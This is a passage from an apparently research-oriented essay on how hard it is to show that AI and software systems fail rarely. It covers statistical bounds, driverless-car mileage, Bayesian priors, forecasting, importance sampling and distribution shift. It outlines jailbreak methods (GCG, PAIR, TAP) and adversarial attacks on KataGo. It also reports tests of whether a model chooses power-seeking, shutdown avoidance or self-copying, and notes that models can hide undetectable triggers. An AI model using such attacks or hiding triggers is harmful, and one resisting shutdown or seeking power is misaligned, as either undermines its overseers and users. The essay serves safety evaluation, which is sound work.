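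Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on records of a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. If the program kept improving at the same pace, its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that probability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

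Littlewood and Strigini explain why testing and repair improve reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so developers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. The rare driving hazards that Koopman describes pose the same problem.

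Another way to seek extreme reliability is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate and calculate the rate of shared failures. But the failures are probably not independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect from independent versions. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Neural networks that are combined may also share failures, especially if their training data overlap.

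For a system that has never failed, Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for someone with no other information about it. After a period *t*₀ without failure, the probability of getting through a further period *t* without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. By the same formula, with tests in place of hours, a model that has passed 520 tests without failing has an even chance of getting through its next 520 uses, which take about 45 seconds at a million uses a day.

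### Driverless miles

Some road failures are much rarer than others, so the same mileage may be enough to support a claim about one but not another. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American traffic. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Estimating a death rate that low to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

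Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. The mileage alone does not settle the claim about deaths, because the calculation requires that nobody died in those miles, and Waymo's main comparison combines fatal crashes with those that caused serious injuries.

Waymo has driven more than enough miles to test the combined category of crashes with a serious injury or death. It estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 such crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate, and Waymo has driven 19 times that distance. It reports 95% fewer of these crashes than the human benchmark, which works out to about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

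These are the company's own comparisons, but an outside study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

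The evidence applies to the streets and cities where the cars drove. The total also combines different versions of the software, and a new version could be worse than the old ones. Most importantly, the miles came from a service already carrying passengers, so Waymo could not have used them to decide whether to start it. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by other methods.

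### Systems that run faster in tests than in use

Butler and Finelli are less pessimistic about systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. They suppose that each test takes a tenth of a second and keep the requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that receives ten inputs a second in use then needs an expected 1.14 million years of testing to produce one failure. The expected time falls to 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and to 16 days for one that receives one input a month. A system that handles few inputs during a mission can have a higher failure rate per input and still meet the requirement, so it needs fewer tests.

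Butler and Finelli thought this would seldom help with the systems they had in mind. A flight computer has to process many inputs a second. Engineers tend to use all the computing power they have, so systems that handle fewer inputs a second usually take longer over each one. Someone also has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Language models fit the exception much better than flight computers do. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and a copy that answers test questions doesn't have to wait for events in the physical world. If each answer takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies could finish the 3 million tests needed for a failure rate of one in a million in a little over eight hours, and the 3 billion needed for one in a billion in just under a year. Agents are slower, but if each task took an hour, 10,000 copies could complete 3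 million tasks in under two weeks.

Computing time is therefore no longer the main obstacle for many claims about language models. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at the pair's earlier work, made this point about software in general. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the test oracle now mattered more than the number of tests.

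If the oracle is a person who takes a minute per answer, judging 3 million answers would take more than 25 working years. An automatic grader is faster, and its false alarms can be few enough for a person to recheck. If it wrongly rejects one good answer in 10,000, it will flag about 300 good answers, which a person can recheck in five hours.

Missed failures are harder to deal with. If the grader recognises only a fraction *s* of failures, passing all *n* tests puts an upper bound of about 3/(*sn*) on the failure rate, instead of 3/*n*. A grader that catches half of the failures doubles the bound, which is tolerable. For a kind of failure that the grader never recognises, *s* is zero and the tests give no upper bound. Testers need examples of failures to measure *s*, but they have few real ones when failures are rare. They can plant artificial failures among the answers, but these may be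 easier for the grader to spot.

The test inputs also limit what passed tests can show. A developer can easily generate 3 million prompts from templates. But if 3,000 templates produce 1,000 prompts each, with a correlation of 0.1 among prompts from the same template, the design effect is about 101. The 3 million prompts then provide about as much evidence as 30,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. Even independent prompts support a claim about real use only if their mix resembles what users will send.

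### Using evidence from before the tests

These sample sizes apply when the tests are the only evidence. Developers usually also know something about how the system was built and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution, called the prior, and combines it with the test results. A strong prior can greatly reduce the number of tests required.

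The prior is hard to justify, even when starting from "no knowledge", because there are several ways to express ignorance mathematically. One common choice treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 520 clean tests, it gives an expected failure rate of 0.19%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.10%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such priors can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends using all the available information openly. It also warns that deliberately cautious numbers may backfire when people use them in later decisions.

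A developer's track record can inform a prior, but it provides limited support. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has produced *n* systems, all of which met their reliability requirement. For someone who knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next system will also meet the requirement is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, and reaching 99% would take 98 successes without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones. AI developers rarely have that many comparable models, and they often change the design and training between models.

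Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior knowledge without requiring a full prior distribution. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues begin with an expert who will commit to only one statement, such as being 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

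If an expert is 99% confident before testing that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000, the worst case is a 99% probability that the rate is exactly 1 in 2,000 and a 1% probability that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next use is then about 1.05%, nearly all of it from that 1%. Fifty clean tests rule out a system that always fails. The worst case for the expert's 1% doubt becomes a failure rate of about 2%, and the chance of failure on the next use drops to 0.057%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% after 50 clean tests. The first figure is an expected failure rate and the second is a 95% bound, but the gap between them shows how much the first depends on the expert's initial confidence.

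More testing soon stops helping because, in the worst case, the expert's 99% probability is all on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000, and no number of clean tests can bring the predicted rate below that. Bishop and colleagues get around this limit by letting the expert assign some probability to the system having no faults. Suppose the expert puts that probability at 50% and keeps the 1% doubt. After 5,000 clean tests, the worst-case chance of failure on the next use is about 1 in 26,000.

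Believing that a program is perfect can be reasonable if it is short, has a simple job and comes with a proof of correctness, but that belief is much harder to defend for a neural network. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to networks by dividing a network's error into three parts. The first comes from inputs whose correct label is uncertain, for example because people disagree about what a picture shows, and no network can remove it. The second comes from the limits of the network's design, and the third from imperfect training. The paper defines a "possibly perfect" network as one in which the second and third parts are zero, so such a network would still fail at the rate set by the first. Closely studied image classifiers and language models make plenty of avoidable mistakes, so a substantial prior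 probability of perfection would need unusually strong evidence.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on work done during development, such as mathematical proofs that small changes to an input do not alter the output. They assume that the tests are independent, the network stays fixed, and the way people use it does not change. Like the work by Bishop and colleagues that it builds on, the method also requires a perfect oracle. A developer who retrains a model every few months would have to show how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version.

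Other methods reduce the number of tests by assuming a mathematical form for the network's behaviour. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and that developers use a procedure called RoMA to show that their networks meet it. RoMA makes small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label each time. It fits a bell curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often they would cross a chosen threshold. The curve can give a probability even for failures that never occurred in the tests.

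On small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, where an exact count was possible, RoMA's estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes. That is good support for estimates of fairly common failures, but a claim of one failure in a billion depends on the far end of the assumed bell curve, where a small error in the curve's shape can change the estimate by a large factor. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve does not fit every kind of network and input.

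Engineers can also change the system so that no single part needs such an extreme guarantee. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its emergency shutdown software had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be justified for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the revised figure, and later tests under realistic conditions supported it with high confidence. By the rule of three, the change reduced the number of tests that had to be passed without a failure from about 30,000 to about 3,000.

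## Can better test methods find or forecast rare failures?

A reliable system handles almost every random test input correctly. Testers can learn more from the same effort by searching for failures, by forecasting them from near-failures, or by making dangerous conditions more common in tests than in real use and correcting for the difference. Each method relies on an assumption about failures that nobody has seen.

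### Searching for failures

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail. Programs that attack language models often use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. One such program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with a prompt and a harmful answer the attacker wants. It uses gradients to find token replacements that should make that answer more likely, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The attacker needs the model's weights, and the resulting prompts often look like gibberish.

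Model-driven red teaming doesn't require access to the target model's weights. A second language model writes a prompt in ordinary language, then repeatedly revises it based on the target's answers. PAIR and TAP are two examples.

The choice of attack method can change which of two models looks safer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares its own method of training a language model to resist attacks with another called Self-RedTeam. An attack called PAIR succeeded 37.2% of the time against the model trained with Self-RedTeam and 7.2% of the time against the model trained with the paper's method. Another attack, GCG, succeeded 23.4% of the time against the Self-RedTeam model and 25.3% of the time against the paper's model, so the Self-RedTeam model looked slightly safer. The paper's method mainly defends against readable prompts like those PAIR writes, so a tester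 who used only PAIR would have seen only its stronger result.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

The clearest example of a search finding failures that ordinary use had missed comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and its strength depends largely on how many positions it examines, which are called visits. About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

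Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, rather than against itself as Go programs usually do in training, and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the replies, but had no access to the weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

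The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It set up positions in which KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary with 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

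The new adversary exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

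The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins over KataGo show a specific gap in KataGo's play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the gap before. Such rings probably arise too rarely in normal games for KataGo to learn how to handle them. More games against strong players would have measured KataGo's win rate against them more precisely, but would not have revealed that a weak player could beat it almost every time.

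A human expert on the team then learned the strategy from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that arise during the attack. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a new version at 32 visits. By the rule of three, it would win at most about 6% of such games if it did not change. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved versions, and it then won 47% of 400 games even with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

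Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They examined later KataGo networks with more of this special training. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. Finally, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the design was to blame. New adversaries beat all three defences by capturing rings:

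| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences still made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary in the first row won 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Another adversary won 81% of games against the network from the nine rounds at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

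Another adversary exploited a weakness that had nothing to do with rings. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Fixing every known kind of failure therefore did not rule out others.

Researchers have since found similar gaps in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studies agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the study ran this test only once per defence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, a trained exploiter eventually won more than half of its games against agents from every training method tested.

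### What a failed search shows

A successful search proves that a failure exists. The meaning of an unsuccessful one depends on how often the same search would have succeeded against a system that does have the problem, and how often against one that does not. Kaur calls these rates *q*₁ and *q*₀. If *n* independent red-teaming campaigns all fail, the tester multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

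[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9). Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. A tester who began with even odds would now put the probability that the model is unsafe at 10%. If an unsafe model fails one ordinary test prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model fails one in 2,000, a model would have to pass about 4,400 such prompts to provide the same evidence.

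Now suppose the campaign still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but also against 85% of acceptable ones. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only two thirds. Five failed campaigns together provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than the single campaign above. If the two rates were equal, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and they do not describe any real red team.

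Testers can easily overcount independent campaigns. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one campaign. A second campaign needs a different person or random seed and must carry nothing over from the first.

The rates are also hard to measure. Measuring *q*₁ requires a positive control, a model that testers know to be unsafe in the relevant way. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The control must also resemble the model under test. If the tested model behaves better when it detects a test and the control does not, testers will overestimate *q*₁. Measuring *q*₀ is harder still, because it requires models known to be acceptable. If testers can only say that *q*₀ is below some value, using that value gives a cautious estimate of the evidence's strength.

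The Go experiments give a rough idea of *q*₁ for one kind of search. In nine rounds of attack and retraining, three adversaries did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat. The final adversary beat all three versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier searches had got stuck and that these versions were no more robust than the last one. If a search of this kind finds an existing weakness six times in nine, one failed search reduces the odds of a weakness by at most a factor of three. The estimate is crude because each adversary started from the one before, so the nine searches were not independent.

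Testers who rely on a search that found no failures must assume that any remaining failure is about as easy to find as the ones in the control. This assumption is reasonable for variants of a known attack but weak for a new kind of failure, such as KataGo giving away stones.

### Forecasting from near misses

A search for failures does not usually show how often they will occur in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that it can find behaviour too rare ever to matter and miss behaviour that does matter. They instead start from ordinary queries and forecast what will happen when users send many more of them.

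The method relies on the randomness in a language model's answers. A query that the model refuses in one test may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. A test that records only "refused" treats a query with an elicitation probability of one in 100 the same as a query with one in a billion. Measuring the probability shows which query is more likely to produce a failure.

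The forecast has four steps.

1. Draw a sample of queries, for example 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
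4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the plot becomes approximately straight far enough into the tail. This means that −ln *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

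For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. The value of −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives the forecasts:

| Queries | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability reached |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9.21 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| Top 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
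| Top 0.01% | 5.18 | about 0.006 (forecast) |
| Top 0.001% | 3.89 | about 0.02 (forecast) |

The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 50 tries. Repeating the tenfold increase between the first two rows would have given 0.01 and then 0.1.

The overall risk can be much higher than the risk from the worst query, because many small probabilities add up. If the law in the example holds throughout the top 1%, asking 1,000 queries once each has only about a 0.5% chance of producing the behaviour, while asking 100,000 queries once each has about a 40% chance. The smaller test would almost certainly miss the behaviour and give no warning of the higher risk at the larger scale.

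### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They ran it on two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on their base models.

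The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Larger samples improved the forecasts, with 86% falling within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000.

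The methods differed most when predicting how many queries would exceed a fixed level of risk that no test query had reached. The straight-line forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. The bell-curve forecasts were off by a factor of 2,000 or more, which illustrates the risk of extrapolating from a bell curve, as RoMA does.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, which can be computed in a single run of the model, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for a key piece of information. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The forecasts also correctly predicted, 75% of the time, when some query would produce the information in more than half of its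 answers.

The method also worked for queries that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that action were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when none of the test instructions had raised the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Choices between two written options may not reflect what a model would do as an agent.

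Forecasts can also help red teams allocate their effort. Jones and colleagues tested this on a choice between a model that is cheaper to run and writes many attacks, and a more expensive one that writes fewer but better attacks. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The forecasts here tended to be slightly too high, especially those made further ahead.

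These results support forecasts for perhaps a hundred or a thousand times as many queries as in the test, but not yet for the billions that popular models receive. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to that scale, but checking this would require billions of test queries. They also assume that real-world queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers change their prompts based on what works.

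The method can forecast a failure only if the test sample contains some sign of it. In the example above, suppose that one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that produces the behaviour 90% of the time, and that other queries show no sign of this. A sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing no such query, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would remain 0.02. But a set of 100,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one, which would make the true worst case 0.9.

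### Making rare failures common

Testers can also create dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use and then correct for the difference, a method called importance sampling. An input that is 1,000 times as common in the tests as in real use counts as a thousandth of an input in the estimated failure rate. The estimate is correct on average as long as every input that could cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the tests.

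Developers use this idea to accelerate driving simulations. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on the test car once every 100,000 miles on real roads, and the simulator makes this happen once every ten miles. In 10,000 simulated miles, the test car faces 1,000 cut-ins and crashes in five of them. Because cut-ins are 10,000 times more frequent in the simulator, each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash, which gives an estimate of one crash per 20 million miles. Without the acceleration, the simulator would have to run for an average of 20 million miles to produce one crash.

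This estimate covers crashes caused by cars cutting in. If the car also has trouble with mattresses on the road, and the simulator does not make those more common, a short simulation will probably contain none and the estimate will be too low. The tester must also know how often cars cut in on real roads, and the simulation must be realistic enough to produce the same crashes.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on problems where they could check the answers. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. For each model and kind of text, they estimated how often the model would pick a particular token as the most likely next one. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true frequencies, then chose tokens with frequencies between one in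 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would almost always have missed the chosen token.

Two importance sampling methods used gradients to find inputs that made the target token more likely, much as GCG does. Both gave more accurate estimates than random sampling. The method that adjusted each position in the text separately worked better on the smaller models, while the one that accounted for combinations of tokens worked better on the larger ones.

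Importance sampling of this kind still has to find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. More generally, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden triggers that no efficient test would find.

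Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate the probabilities without finding any failing input. They recorded the network's internal values just before it chose a token, and split each record into two parts that both affected the choice. They then combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would lead to the target token. This was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. It relies on the two parts being independent, so that artificial combinations occur as often as real ones.

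Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches on similar small models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and gave an estimate of zero. The method based on combining internal values tended to overestimate, because the two parts were uncorrelated but not independent. Parulekar and Liu also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. To deal with the zeros, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true frequencies, which a tester would not know in practice.

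Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event can be reached in nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The program starts with many sets of internal values and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It copies them, changes the copies slightly and again keeps the closest. It estimates the event's probability by multiplying together the fractions of sets kept in each round.

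When overestimates and underestimates counted as equally bad, this method was more accurate than the older method of combining internal values on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted as much worse, the older method could do better because its estimates were usually too high. A developer looking for catastrophic failures may prefer overestimates, even though they cause more false alarms. The new method also depends on a mathematical model of which internal values normally occur, so its estimates will be wrong if that model is wrong about rare values.

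Working with small models, Wu and Hilton could check estimates down to one in a billion, but only for single tokens and random strings of text. Even with 4.3 billion inputs, their rarest tokens appeared only about four times, so the measured frequencies used to check those estimates are themselves rough. Jones and colleagues studied commercial models and more realistic behaviour, but could check their forecasts only against sets of at most 100,000 different queries.

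### Combining proof with sampling

If a tester can prove that a system behaves correctly on most of its inputs, only the rest need testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes DiSE, a tool that does this for ordinary software. It divides the possible inputs into regions according to the program's "if" statements. For each region, an automatic solver tries to prove that the result is always right or always wrong. DiSE tests random inputs from the regions where the solver fails, and weights each region by how often its inputs occur in use.

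One of Ray and Thakkar's examples is a safety monitor that can fail only for readings of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of its inputs. The solver rules out failure for all lower readings at once. Every random test then uses a higher reading, compared with about one in 176 without the solver.

Suppose the solver finds no failures but leaves unsettled a region that contains a share *w* of the inputs in use. To show with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is at most *τ*, the tester needs about 3*w*/*τ* tests in that region without a failure. For a failure rate of one in a billion, random testing alone takes three billion tests. Three million are enough if the unsettled region contains one input in 1,000, and 3,000 are enough if it contains one in a million. If it contains less than one in a billion, no further tests are needed, since even a program that always failed there would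 meet the requirement.

Ray and Thakkar calculated those savings from the formula rather than measuring them. In an experiment on a program that classifies server load, DiSE needed about 520 runs to decide whether the program met its target, including in cases where random testing was still undecided after 200,000 runs. The advantage was much smaller on 126 programs from a software verification competition, where DiSE gave the narrower range for the estimated quantity on 64 programs and random sampling did so on 62. DiSE also obtained an exact answer for 59 programs, which sampling alone cannot do.

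All of these programs were ordinary software that worked with whole numbers. The savings depend on a solver settling almost all of the inputs, which is much harder for a large neural network. Ray and Thakkar assume nothing about what the remaining failures look like, but they do assume that the tester knows exactly how often inputs fall in the region the solver left unsettled. If that region seemed to contain one input in 1,000 but actually contains one in 100, the three million clean tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 100 million, which is ten times the required rate.

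## Do test conditions match the conditions of use?

Ray and Thakkar's savings depend on knowing how often each kind of input occurs in use. Ordinary random testing has a similar weakness. The tester draws inputs from one distribution, Q, but wants to know the failure rate under the deployment distribution, P. If no test fails, the tester can put an upper bound on the failure rate under Q, but this bounds the failure rate under P only if the tester can justify an assumption that connects P to Q.

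### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose a model never fails on short requests but fails on 10% of long ones, and long requests are much rarer in the tests than in use.

| | Tests (Q) | Real use (P) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are long | 0.01% | 20% |
| Failure rate on long requests | 10% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.001% | 2% |

The model has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 such tests without a failure. If it does, the tester would use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 0.03%. That bound is correct for the tests, but the failure rate in use is 67 times as high. Running ten million tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The tests would produce about 100 failures, giving an estimate close to one in 100,000, which is 2,000 times too low for real use.

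Kaur argues more generally that all of a model's failures may lie among inputs that the tests almost never cover but that make up nearly all of real use.

If no kind of input is more than *k* times as common in use as in the tests, and the tests represent each kind fairly, then the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the tests. In the example *k* is 2,000, so 10,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate in use is below 60%. If half of the test requests were long, *k* would fall to 1.6, and the same number of tests would find about 500 failures.

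### Benchmark prompts and real conversations

Kaur compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity used the words in the prompts, and the other used a small neural network that represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to one another was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them is not evidence about ordinary use.

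Kaur cautions that the 9,089 queries sample only ordinary chat, while real use also includes deliberate attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench imitate hostile requests, so they could closely resemble what attackers send even if they differ greatly from ordinary chat. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

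Prompts that are worded differently also do not necessarily have different failure rates, since a model may handle them equally well. The comparison shows that a developer who applies benchmark results to ordinary use needs a reason to think the model behaves similarly in both.

### Describing the conditions of use

Engineers who build automated trains and cars try to connect test conditions to conditions of use by defining an operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as the weather, the type of road or track and the traffic rules. An ODD narrows the problem because the operator can keep the system out of untested conditions. But a list of conditions does not include how often each one occurs.

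Wiesbrock needs these frequencies to weight the test cases, and shows how to estimate them for obstacle detection on driverless trains. The engineers first write an ontology, a structured list of the things a train may meet and their possible properties. It covers the track, signals, roads that cross the track, weather and people. Ten properties with five settings each have almost ten million combinations, too many to estimate a probability for each. So the engineers estimate how common each setting is by itself, which takes 50 numbers, and use simple functions to describe the important dependencies, such as summer being warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates a full probability distribution that fits these estimates and dependencies. Testers can also use the distribution to reweight results from older tests.

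How often conditions occur together matters as much as how often each occurs. If there is fog 5% of the time and darkness 50% of the time, a detector that fails only in dark fog could have a failure rate anywhere from zero to 5%, even if both separate frequencies are exactly right.

A railway company can count its level crossings, look up the number of foggy days and stop the trains in conditions outside the ODD. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can do much less of this. People use the assistant because it accepts requests that nobody listed in advance, and one conversation may move from a recipe to a contract to a medical symptom. Restricting it to a narrow job, such as answering questions about train tickets, would make its ODD easier to define but rule out most of its uses.

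The developer can still draw a random sample of past conversations, as a hospital can with its X-rays, but that sample will not include new kinds of requests. Suppose 5% of next month's requests will be unlike anything in the sample. Even if the model passed a million tests from the sample, the upper bound on next month's failure rate would be just over 5%, because the model might fail on every new request, although that is unlikely. If many requests come from situations that are each rare, collecting more conversations reduces the share of new requests only slowly.

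### Changes after the tests

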